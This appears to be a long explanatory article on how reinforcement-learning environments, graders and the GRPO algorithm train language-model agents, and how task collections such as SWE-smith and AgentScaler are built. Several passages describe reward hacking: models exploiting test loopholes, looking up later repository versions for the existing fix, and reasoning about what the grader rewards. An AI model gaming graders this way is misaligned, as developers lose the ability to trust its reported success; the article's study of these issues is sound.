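# Reinforcement-learning environments for training language models: how they build general ability and how to tell whether they do

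## What a reinforcement-learning environment is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and changes in ways that raise that score. A reinforcement-learning environment is the world in which the program acts. For a language model, a program trained on a very large corpus to predict text, the environment is software, such as a Linux machine, a replica of a shopping site, a spreadsheet, or a shop's order database. The model attempts a task there, an automatic grader scores the result, and the training procedure uses the score to adjust the model.

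Training in environments is part of post-training, which covers all the training a model undergoes once it can predict text. The older method at this stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. Zhang (2026) explains in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* that an example records one course of action, whereas a model at work has to issue a command, read the error and recover in a world that its command has changed. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly wrote, in a post reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), that environments let a model "take actions, see outcomes", so developers can hope for more than imitation of experts. AI companies now train models on large collections of environments, hoping that the skills carry over to work the models never practised.

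### One task, from instruction to score

Zhang's running example is a Linux machine whose web service will not start. The machine is a container, a sealed-off software copy of a computer. A training system can create the container, let a model damage it, and then delete it.

Suppose the service runs on nginx, a common web-server program, and the fault is in its configuration file, where a custom log format is used above the line that defines it. (A model in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) made this mistake while setting up a server, and then had to repair it.) The model receives a short instruction in plain English, such as "nginx on this machine does not start; get it serving pages on port 8080". The rest of the task is stored in files. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the folder that holds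 each task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing models). Besides the instruction, the folder contains a recipe for building the container, a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows one valid way to complete the task.

The model now makes an attempt, which is one complete try at the task. In *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026), it types one command per turn into a shell, the text window through which people operate a Linux machine. The shell stays open between turns, so file changes persist and processes keep running. After each command, the model is shown the output and whether the command succeeded. It can see the whole exchange so far when it writes the next command.

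In a good attempt at the nginx repair, the model might first run `nginx -t`, which checks the configuration without starting the server, and get an unknown log format error. It then opens the file, moves the definition above the line that uses it, and reruns the check, which now passes. Finally, it starts the server, requests a page to check that the server returns it, and declares the task complete. During training, Gandhi and colleagues also cut off any attempt that reached 16 turns or 16,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes).

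Real attempts are messier, as a comparison in *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows. *SETA* compared untrained and trained versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a task of installing and configuring nginx. Each version began with a command that used `sudo`, the usual way to get administrator rights, and found that the container had no `sudo`. One untrained version then tried to use `sudo` to install `sudo`, which failed in the same way. The trained version left out `sudo` and continued.

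After the attempt, the grader runs tests that the model has never seen. For the broken server, a test might request a page and check that the server answers. Gandhi and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the final tests pass and 0 if they do not. Shen and colleagues give partial credit equal to the share of tests passed, plus a bonus for passing them all. On their nginx task, the untrained model passed one of the eight tests and the trained model passed all eight, though this is a single case they chose as an illustration.

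Under either rule, the reward depends only on the machine's final state. Deleting the offending log line would earn the same reward as repairing it, unless one of the tests checks for the log. Models do find such loopholes. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high reward without doing what the task was meant to require.

### The parts and their names

Zhang identifies five parts in every environment of this kind. In addition to the broken server, Zhang gives the example of a customer who wants to return a purchase.

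| Part | Broken web server | Returned purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Get the service running | Handle the return within a written policy |
| State | Files and running processes | An order database |
| Actions | Shell commands | Calls that look up an order or issue a refund; messages to the customer |
| Grader | A hidden test that the service responds | A comparison of the database with its correct final state, plus checks on policy and on what the model told the customer |
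| Harness | A loop that passes commands to the shell and output back to the model | A similar loop, with a simulated customer in the conversation |

A language model on its own turns text into text and keeps no memory between calls. *Environments*, a page of NVIDIA's documentation for its training software, explains that the harness turns a model into an agent by calling it repeatedly, carrying out its actions, managing the history and deciding when the task is over. Some harnesses are simple. Terminus 2, released with the Terminal-Bench benchmark, lets the model act only by sending keystrokes to a terminal. Pi and colleagues describe the fixed format it requires for replies, with fields for the model's analysis, its plan, its commands and whether the task is complete. Even a simple harness involves design choices. The one that Shen and colleagues use shortens any output over 1,000 characters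 to its first and last 500. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) describes more elaborate harnesses that add planning modes, stored skills and subordinate agents, so the text the model receives at a given step is no longer a plain record of what has happened. A score on a task therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

The distinction between environment and task matters more for transfer. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the environment as where the agent is and what it can do there. A task adds what the agent should do, so one environment can hold many tasks. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, report that a single replica of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment commonly has just one, because setting up another code repository is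 cheap.

Changing the task alone can greatly change the difficulty. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) cites Calendar Gym, an environment for scheduling meetings built by the company Turing. With the software unchanged, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instructions named each calendar by its identifier, and about 40% of the time when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language.

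At step $t$, the machine is in a state $s_t$, which consists of all its files and processes. The model receives only an observation $o_t$, such as the output of the last command, and produces an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state according to a transition rule, $s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. When the attempt ends at step $N$, the grader returns a reward $r = R(s_N)$ between 0 and 1. The model, with adjustable weights $\theta$, is a policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$, which gives a probability for each possible next action based on everything observed and done so far. Training adjusts $\theta$ to maximize the average reward across all tasks and the model's attempts at them. Luo and colleagues define an environment by its states, actions and transition rule, and a task by its reward function, starting states, time limit and discount factor, which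 sets how much later rewards count.

As a minimal test of soundness, *UI-Mate* (2026), which builds tasks in desktop software, requires a grader to give $R = 0$ in the starting state and $R = 1$ in a reference completed state. This rules out a grader that passes the task before any work has been done. It does not prove that the grader matches the instruction, which *UI-Mate* checks in a separate stage.

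People in the field use "environment" and related terms in different ways. In *ARISE* (2026), a task includes its environment and tools. In *ClawLoop* (2026), "harness" means the sandbox in which the agent operates. NVIDIA counts the tasks, the harness and the grader as parts of the environment. Barber and Denain found that some people use "environment" for one container with one task, and others for a whole collection of containers. This makes published counts hard to compare. Shen and colleagues advertise over 4,500 environments, each a single task, whereas the catalogue in Hugging Face's *Environments* lists Agent World Model with 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks. To judge how varied a collection is, a reader needs to know how many different worlds it contains, which the advertised count may not show.

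### How graders differ by domain

Mathematics environments need the fewest parts. The grader compares the model's final answer with a stored one, and there may be no world for the model to act in.

For code, the usual grader is a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of software and check what it does. In the standard arrangement Barber and Denain describe, the task starts with a code repository that fails certain tests, the model edits the code, and the grader runs the tests again. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bugs from public projects, require the failing tests to pass and the tests that already passed to keep passing, so a repair that breaks something else earns nothing. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many different solutions pass the tests and some are better engineered than others, but the tests don't measure that difference.

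Office and customer-service software mostly keeps its records in databases, so a grader can compare the final state of the database with the correct one. The model can look things up in any order as long as the right refund goes to the right customer. But this comparison can't show whether the model told the customer the truth. The benchmark τ²-bench, from which Zhang takes the example of the returned purchase, therefore requires the model to make the right changes, give the user the right information, and reach the right final state.

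No test or comparison can establish whether some work, such as a research report, is good. A second language model then grades the result against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Lee (2026), in *The Training Grounds*, recommends this only where no programmatic check exists, because running code is faster, cheaper and more consistent than asking a model to judge. Designers also combine methods. *The Environment Model*, documentation from Prime Intellect, which hosts a public collection of environments, shows a reward weighted 80% on correctness and 20% on format. Zhang describes systems that give no rubric credit until the work passes a structural check.

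Executable checks do seem harder to exploit than model judges, as Zhang says, but calling them "hard to game" is too optimistic. The people Barber and Denain interviewed named robustness against reward hacking as their most important criterion of quality, and one of their examples came from code with unit tests, where a model can find the existing fix by looking up later versions of the repository.

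Environments have developed as people became able to grade more kinds of task. Luo and colleagues, who analysed more than 2,000 publications, describe a progression from toy problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, through video games and simulated robots to language-based environments. *A Reference Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks* (2026) notes that simulation avoids training on physical machines, which is costly and sometimes dangerous. Games are also convenient because they come with a score. Researchers called collections of these environments "gyms", and Hugging Face's *OpenEnv*, a common interface for today's environments, still uses the commands of that period, `reset()` to begin an attempt and `step()` to take an action. Reinforcement learning for language models at first relied mainly on ratings of their answers and involved little tool use. According to Barber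 and Denain, the present wave began in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, which was trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Laboratories have since moved on to software tools and office work, such as filing expense reports, building pivot tables and updating customer records. In these domains someone has to write the grader and often has to build a replica of the software as well.

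### Practice and exam

An environment has three main uses. Reinforcement learning uses its scores to update the model, while benchmarking uses them only to measure the model. The third use is to produce examples for supervised training. A model makes many attempts, the grader picks out the successful ones, and the same model or another one learns to imitate them.

Barber and Denain found that environments are used primarily for reinforcement learning. An employee of one firm that builds them estimated that requests for this use were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarking. Supervised training is less demanding of an environment because a model can learn from one good attempt at a task, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different scores. Shen and colleagues used the same collection of environments for both. For the supervised training, they had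 a stronger model, Kimi-K2.5, make 1,488 attempts, kept the 1,112 that earned full marks, and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate those.

The same environment can be used for both training and evaluation. Prime Intellect states that training environments and tests of agents are "the same abstraction", and its software runs either from one definition. Hugging Face's catalogue lists a version of Terminal-Bench 2, meant for evaluation, in the same format as the Agent World Model set, meant for training. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a training library that runs tasks in the Harbor format, which Terminal-Bench also uses. Whether a task serves for training or evaluation depends on how people use it and whether they keep the two uses separate, not on anything in the task folder.

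Keeping them apart takes effort. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and a model's score is the share it solves. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which tested automated researchers on improving an agent, divided those tasks by difficulty into 36 for development and 53 for final testing, and let the researchers work only with the 36. Gandhi and colleagues warn that training on a fixed benchmark risks fitting the model to a narrow set of tasks. They generated their own tasks before Terminal-Bench 2.0 came out, so those tasks could not have been copied from it.

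Even after copies are excluded, training tasks can closely resemble a benchmark. Pi and colleagues converted existing collections of mathematics, coding and software-repair problems to the Terminal-Bench format, added newly generated command-line tasks with the same folder structure, and filtered the material for overlap with benchmarks. They then trained models to imitate attempts at these tasks, all made with the same harness they used for testing. Their largest model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 3.4% to 27.4%. Some of that rise may be skill that would help on any Linux machine, and some may be familiarity with this kind of task and this way of replying, but the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

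## How attempts in an environment change a model

A training algorithm converts a grader's scores into changes to the model's weights. For tasks with automatic graders, the standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares the scores.

### One training step

At each step, the training program picks a batch of tasks and has the model make a group of $G$ attempts at each one from the same starting state. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random, according to its computed probabilities. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 8 attempts per task in environments such as a web shop and a simulated household, while *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. The grader scores every attempt, and the program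 then adjusts the weights to make the actions in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable.

The rule for this adjustment is the policy gradient. Let $\tau$ stand for a whole attempt and $h_t$ for everything the model has observed and done before its action $a_t$. Training tries to raise the average reward $J(\theta)$. Its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights $\theta$ raises it fastest, is

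$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \Big].$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the reward for the attempt, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the attempts the model might make. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make action $a_t$ more probable in situation $h_t$. The program multiplies these directions by the reward, adds them up, and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction. The environment's transition rule does not appear in the formula, because changing the model's weights does not change how a Linux machine responds to a command. Developers can therefore train a model in any software environment they can run and grade, even without equations for how it behaves.

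In this plain form the update is noisy. With pass/fail rewards it strengthens everything in a successful attempt and ignores the failures. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect on that task, leaves the average direction the same and reduces the noise. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), takes its baseline from a second model, typically about as large as the first, which learns to predict rewards. GRPO does without the second model and uses the average score of the group. It gives attempt $i$ the advantage

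$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\mathrm{mean}$ is the group's average reward, and $\mathrm{std}$ is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards typically lie from that average. The advantage takes the place of $R(\tau)$ in the policy gradient.

Suppose a model tries to repair the broken web server eight times and succeeds twice. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. Two rewards lie 0.75 above it and six lie 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2)/8} = 0.433$. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Other results give other values:

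| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. When all eight attempts get the same score, none is better or worse than the average, so the model learns nothing from the task. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so programmers add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. The exact values also depend on how the software computes the standard deviation. If it divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$, the two successes get +1.62.

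GRPO also limits how much a model can change. Attempts made with the old weights become a poor guide once the weights have changed a lot, so the algorithm tracks the ratio $\rho$ between an action's new probability and its old one, and replaces $\hat{A}_i$ with $\min\big(\rho \hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$, where $\mathrm{clip}$ keeps $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and an action in a successful attempt had a probability of 10%, that attempt stops increasing the action's probability once it reaches 12%. A separate penalty grows as the model's probabilities become more different from those of a reference copy saved earlier.

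### Why the pass rate matters

Let $p$ be the model's pass rate on a task. A pass/fail reward averages $p$. It lies $1-p$ above that average with probability $p$, and $p$ below it with probability $1-p$, so its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The model's success rate also determines the strength of the update. Suppose a share $p$ of the attempts in a large group succeeds. Without the division by the standard deviation, each success has an advantage of $1-p$ and each failure has an advantage of $-p$. Averaged over all attempts, the push towards the successes is $p(1-p)$, and the push away from the failures is equally strong. Both are strongest when the model succeeds half the time, and they vanish at 0% and 100%. In *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, Zhang concludes that builders should choose tasks whose outcome is uncertain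 for the current model, and should choose again as it improves. On this view, keeping the hardest tasks is a mistake, because a task the model always fails is as useless for training as one it always passes.

Dividing by the standard deviation flattens the curve. Bay and Yearick, in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), prove that for pass/fail rewards the first GRPO update on a task with $k$ successes equals

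$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average directions that would make the successful and the failed attempts more probable, and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. In large groups $\sigma$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a task with a 5% pass rate gets 44% of the maximum push, compared with 19% when the algorithm doesn't divide by $\sigma$.

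Researchers disagree about whether that extra weight is desirable. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division because dividing favours very easy and very hard tasks over those in between. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that without the division, tasks with many failures and a few successes count for less, and these may be valuable to learn from. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO raised the average pass rate on the hardest quarter of tasks to 99%, and Dr. GRPO raised it to 88%. But each simulated task had a single adjustable number of its own, whereas all tasks in a language model share the same weights, so the result is only weak evidence about language models.

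Neither version learns anything from a group whose scores are all the same, which happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the recorded pass rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They found that 44% of the problems would produce no update with groups of 8, and 17% would produce none with groups of 64. A third algorithm, DAPO, discards such groups and samples more tasks to replace them, so it generates attempts that it never uses.

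The same arithmetic explains a rule of thumb among environment builders. Several people whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains a success is $1 - 0.98^G$, which is 15% for 8 attempts, 73% for 64 and 92% for 128. If a task yields no success, it may be too hard for now or impossible because of a mistake in its files. One founder told these apart by having a person attempt the task without seeing the solution.

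Partial credit can make some of these tasks usable for training. If no attempt passes all eight tests, but one passes three and another passes only one, their scores differ and training still updates the model. The designer then has to make sure that passing three tests is progress towards passing all eight.

A strong update is not necessarily a useful one, because $p(1-p)$ measures only the size of an update, not its direction. Zhang cites a finding from SWE-smith, a system that generates software bugs for training, that a task's difficulty rating predicted whether a model could solve it but not how much the task helped in training.

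### Warm starts, curricula and mixtures

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviours the model already produces at least occasionally, so it can't strengthen one that never appears in an attempt. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as amplifying behaviours learned in pretraining, the initial training on text.

Liu, Guan and colleagues encountered this problem with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026). The model's success rate was near zero in both WebShop, a simulated online store, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory for multi-stage experiments. In WebShop, 20 steps of reinforcement learning raised the rate to 34.4%, presumably because the model had occasional successes to learn from. In SciWorld, the rate stayed near zero even after extensive training. The researchers then trained the model to imitate expert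 demonstrations from SciWorld and some of its own attempts in other environments, and used the result as a new starting point.

A warm start trains the model to imitate recorded actions before reinforcement learning begins. *DeepSeekMath* shows that imitation follows the same formula as the policy gradient, with a weight of 1 on every example. Imitation therefore makes the recorded actions more probable, but it doesn't teach the model to avoid failed ones. Zhang recommends ending the warm start as soon as the model reliably follows the harness's reply format and completes some tasks. A small model may fail every attempt if it has had too little imitation, but too much makes a model settle into one way of working, which leaves reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to compare.

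The choice of demonstrations also has lasting effects. Liu and colleagues found that when a model was later trained in other environments, its performance stayed stable in environments the warm-start demonstrations had covered but dropped significantly in those they had left out.

A curriculum deals with the same problem by ordering the tasks, usually from easy to hard, and seems to help a little in some cases. Xi and colleagues divided the tasks in five environments by difficulty and trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on them in different orders. Training on easy tasks before hard ones beat the reverse order in nine of the ten comparisons, though never by more than four percentage points. It gave the best result of all the arrangements, including random mixing, in only five.

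TextCraft, a crafting game and one of the study's five environments, shows the effect of the pass rate more directly. The smaller model began with a success rate of 2.3% on the hard tasks. Training on easy tasks alone raised this to 49.4%, while training on the hard tasks raised it to 42.2%. The larger model began at 16.0% and improved more from training on the hard tasks, reaching 57.3%, compared with 47.4% from the easy tasks. This pattern is consistent with the smaller model rarely having a success on the hard tasks to learn from. In the other four environments, both models began at 6.5% or more on the hard tasks, and training on those tasks gave the better result on them in seven of eight comparisons. However, the smaller model on TextCraft is the only case with such a low starting rate, so testing the explanation would require more cases like it.

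Pass rates rise during training, so even a well-chosen set of tasks needs updating. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since those at 0% may become learnable after some training, and retiring a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. A task at 70% is still informative, with 84% of the maximum variance, but retiring it frees computing time for harder tasks. Zhang describes GenEnv, a system that automates this adjustment. A second model generates the tasks and earns a reward of $\exp(-\beta(\hat{p} - 0.5)^2)$, where $\hat{p}$ is the success rate of the model in training and $\beta$ sets how sharply the reward falls as $\hat{p}$ moves away from 50%.

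Developers who want one model to do many kinds of work can mix tasks from several environments in the same run. GRPO makes this fairly easy because it compares an attempt only with other attempts at the same task, so a spreadsheet task with partial credit and a pass/fail server repair don't need a common scoring scale. Xi and colleagues found that mixing gave a better overall balance across their environments than training on one. But the updates all act on the same weights, so a faulty environment can damage the whole model. In customer-service tasks, for example, an attempt may fail because the simulated customer misbehaves. Zhang reports that the AutoForge system leaves those attempts out of the update.

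### What a single score leaves out

GRPO normally gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. In the server example, a successful attempt might include three pointless commands before the repair, and all three get +1.73. A failed attempt might begin with the right diagnosis and then ruin the configuration file, and the diagnosis still gets −0.58. The final score contains no information about which step made the difference.

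Comparing attempts recovers some of it. Suppose both successful attempts and three of the six failures began with the configuration check, `nginx -t`, and the other three failures began by trying to restart the server. The check receives a total of 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = +1.73, and the restart receives −1.73. In general, the update makes a first command more probable if it was more common among the successes than among the failures. A useless command can meet that condition by chance, but these accidents should average out over many groups.

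This works less well later in an attempt. The eight attempts begin in the same situation, but by the tenth command each may have left the machine in a different state, so few face the same choice. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that a reward at the end may not be sufficient or efficient for complex problems. It also tests process supervision, in which a second model scores each step of the reasoning. The advantage of a token is then the sum of the normalized scores for the steps from that point on. This feedback is more detailed, but the scoring model must be trained to judge unfinished solutions, and the model being scored may learn to exploit the scoring model's mistakes. Zhang reports that systems for generating environments generally use a single reward at the end.

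### General habits and local ones

An update strengthens whatever is more common in successful attempts, which can include both general skills and details of a single environment. In a replica of a shopping site, one attempt might succeed because the model lists the customer's requirements and checks the product page against them before buying. Another might succeed because the model has learned that the price filter is the third link from the top and that the grader accepts answers in a certain format. Checking requirements would help in other shops and in much other work, while the memorized details are useless once the site changes its layout. Both attempts get a reward of 1 and, if they are in the same group, the same advantage.

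*Physics of RL*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, models the competition between the two. Suppose a share $q$ of attempts uses a general habit and earns an average reward $u$, while the rest rely on local knowledge and earn $v$. The overall average is $qu + (1-q)v$. If one adjustable number sets $q$ through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, then the gradient with respect to that number is

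$$q(1-q)(u - v).$$

A habit that appears in 1% of attempts gets a push about 25 times weaker than one that appears in half of them, even if both raise the reward equally. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* calls such dynamics "rich-get-richer", and they are one reason a warm start can have lasting effects. The model also learns from attempts without the general habit, so $v$ rises. Once $v$ reaches $u$, the push towards the general habit stops, even if that habit would do much better elsewhere. In the extreme case, a model could memorize a table of good actions for every training environment and earn full reward.

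Training in many environments might be expected to build general habits because the same weights serve every environment. Updates from a shop, a server and a spreadsheet can all strengthen the habit of checking one's work, while only updates from the shop strengthen knowledge of its menus. In the toy model, a general habit that starts out rare can therefore prevail if there are enough environments and it carries over between them better than local knowledge does. The essay assumes this difference in carry-over and does not measure it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) goes further by presenting a framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers tested the framework on actual training runs.

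A general habit can also be undesirable. The main example in *Physics of RL* is a model that reasons about what the grader will reward, a habit that could earn it more reward in every environment with a grader.

It is often hard to tell from a trained model's behaviour whether it has learned a general skill or only how one environment works. After Xi and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on easy tasks in BabyAI, a simple grid world, its average attempt fell from 10.76 turns to 4.19. They interpreted this as more efficient exploration, but the model might instead have become familiar with how that grid world works. The training setup also favoured short attempts by cutting them off after 10 turns.

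The small model that got past the missing `sudo` is a similar case. It still tried `sudo` first, so it had not simply memorized that these containers lack the command. Its recovery looks like a general ability, but it may have learned only how to respond to that one error message, which could have appeared in many of its training containers. If so, a different missing program might have stopped it.

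## How collections of environments are built, filtered and sold

The people who assemble a model's training tasks determine how many different situations it meets, such as missing programs, broken servers and unfamiliar shops. Most of them follow similar steps. They choose a source, such as public code, a list of software tools or a website worth copying, and use it to generate a world and an objective. They get the world to run, which for real software means installing it and its dependencies. Then they write a grader and filter out tasks that are impossible, too easy or copied from a benchmark. If they also want examples for a warm start, they have a strong model attempt the remaining tasks and keep its successful attempts.

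Two systems from 2025 show the whole production process. SWE-smith introduces bugs into working software, while AgentScaler takes descriptions of software tools and builds an environment where they work.

### Breaking working code

Bugs that programmers have already fixed are the obvious source of coding tasks. GitHub, a large host of public code, stores such fixes as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. SWE-bench, the benchmark that includes SWE-bench Verified, takes a fix and builds a container for the version of the code that preceded it. This method yields few tasks, because few pull requests both resolve a reported problem and change the tests in a meaningful way. Installing many old versions of a project also takes a lot of human work.

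In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reversed the order by first getting the current version of a repository running and then putting bugs into it. They began with the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages, dropped those with fewer than 1,000 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users), and removed the 12 repositories that SWE-bench uses for testing. A language model then installed each repository and ran its tests, at an average cost of $0.72. One of the researchers read the model's work, wrote down the steps that had succeeded, and checked that more than 80% of the tests passed. This took about 18 hours for 128 repositories, and the researcher gave up on 17 others.

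The bugs came from five methods:

| Method | Candidates that broke a test | Tasks kept | Average cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model puts a deliberate mistake into a function | 56.0% | 17,887 | 0.38¢ |
| A language model rewrites a function from its name and description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 3.93¢ |
| A program makes random changes, such as removing a loop or swapping an operator | 40.2% | 15,641 | 0 |
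| A language model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 5.53¢ |
| A program combines bugs from the same file or module | 96.9% | 10,092 | 0 |

The prompt for deliberate mistakes includes three suggestions picked at random from a list, such as shifting a loop boundary by one or hiding an error. It also forbids comments that point out the bug, because the model tended to add them.

Yang and colleagues applied each candidate bug, ran the project's tests, and kept the bug if at least one test that used to pass now failed. As in SWE-bench Verified, the failing tests and those that still pass together serve as the grader. Every task is solvable, because undoing the bug solves it. They discarded about half the candidates. Some changed code that no test covers, and others were not bugs, since a model that rewrites a function from its description may write it correctly.

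A language model then wrote the instruction as a bug report, using the bug, one of the failing tests and the test output. The wording of the instruction affected what a model learned in training. A model trained with these reports tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of 500 benchmark tasks. When the instruction contained a failing test instead, the trained model did so in only 127, presumably because its training examples had started with a ready-made reproduction and so never showed that step. SWE-smith also leaves the failing tests in the repository, where the model can run them, which makes a bug easier to find than one that no existing test detects.

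The collection has 50,137 tasks and cost $1,360, or less than three cents a task, plus about 20 hours of human work. The $1,360 paid for bug reports for only about 10,000 of the tasks. Tasks from the same repository share a container image, so the collection takes up only 295 gigabytes. Yang and colleagues estimate that a separate image for each task, as in SWE-bench, would have required 50 to 150 terabytes.

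To collect successful attempts, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet try 8,686 of the tasks. It made 17,906 attempts, and 6,457 (36%) succeeded. They kept at most three successes per task, because many examples of easily solved tasks had made trained models worse. This left 5,016 successes. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate them, without reinforcement learning, raised its score on SWE-bench Verified by 33.4 points, to 40.2%.

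### Building a business from tool descriptions

Office and customer-service software usually comes without public code and tests. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentScaler, an Alibaba system that builds environments from descriptions of tools alone. Each description names a function a program can call and the parameters it takes, such as a customer number. The researchers collected more than 30,000 of these descriptions.

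Their design is based on the idea that every tool either reads from a database, such as to look up an order, or writes to one, such as to issue a refund. A simulated business therefore needs only a database and some code for each tool.

To find out which tools belong together, the researchers turned each tool's list of parameters $P_i$ into a vector $\phi(P_i)$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They linked two tools if their vectors pointed in sufficiently similar directions:

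$$E = \{(i,j) : \mathrm{sim}(\phi(P_i), \phi(P_j)) > c,\ i \neq j\}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of links, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and $c$ is a threshold. A clustering algorithm then divided this network into more than 1,000 domains, groups of tools with many links among themselves and few links to other tools. Similar parameters are weak evidence that one tool's output is useful to another, so a language model checked the pairs of tools in each domain and corrected the links. The researchers derived a database structure for each domain from its tools' parameters and wrote every tool as Python code that works on that database.

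AgentScaler fills a domain's database with invented records and picks a tool at random. It then follows the links from tool to tool until it reaches a dead end or a maximum length, supplying the parameters and running the call at each step. In a domain with tools for finding a customer, listing orders and issuing a refund, the chain might find a particular customer, list her orders and refund one of them. The researchers turn the chain into a request for a simulated customer to make. The grader will check for the database state that the chain produced.

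Because the solution comes before the request, every request has a solution. But the requests follow whatever chains the network allows, which may not match what real customers ask for. *ToolSpace* (2026) instead links two tools if a call to one followed a call to the other in real records, and weights the link by how often that happened. A chain enters the training set only if, when replayed from the starting state, it passes checks on the final state, the sequence of calls and the output.

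Fang and colleagues then had a model serve the simulated customers, and filtered its attempts in three ways. They removed malformed conversations and very repetitive reasoning. They kept an attempt only if the database ended in the correct state. This check doesn't work for requests that only read data, because the database never changes and a model that did nothing would pass. For those requests, they required the model's calls and parameters to match the expected ones exactly, which also discards correct answers reached by another route. They kept successful attempts in which a tool had returned an error, so that the training data would include recoveries.

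The researchers again trained by imitation, first on general domains and then on specific ones. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters improved on all three parts of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, rising from 26.3% to 55.3% on telecom tasks and from 58.8% to 70.2% on retail tasks, but only from 58% to 60% on airline tasks. Its score on one part of ACEBench, another test of tool use, fell from 86.7% to 82.7%. AgentScaler's worlds have the same form as those of τ²-bench. The researchers noticed that the databases and tools they generated for the domains in the earlier τ-bench closely matched the official ones.

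### Why builders discard so much

SWE-smith lost half its candidates, but filtering removes far more when the candidates are real code changes. *SWE-Next* (2026) examined 102,582 pairs of code versions, from before and after a merged pull request, in 3,971 repositories. The researchers ran the tests on both versions and kept a pair only if the change made more tests pass and broke none. That left 2,308 tasks, or one in 44 pairs. Running the candidates took only 30 hours, partly because versions from the same few months could share an installation.

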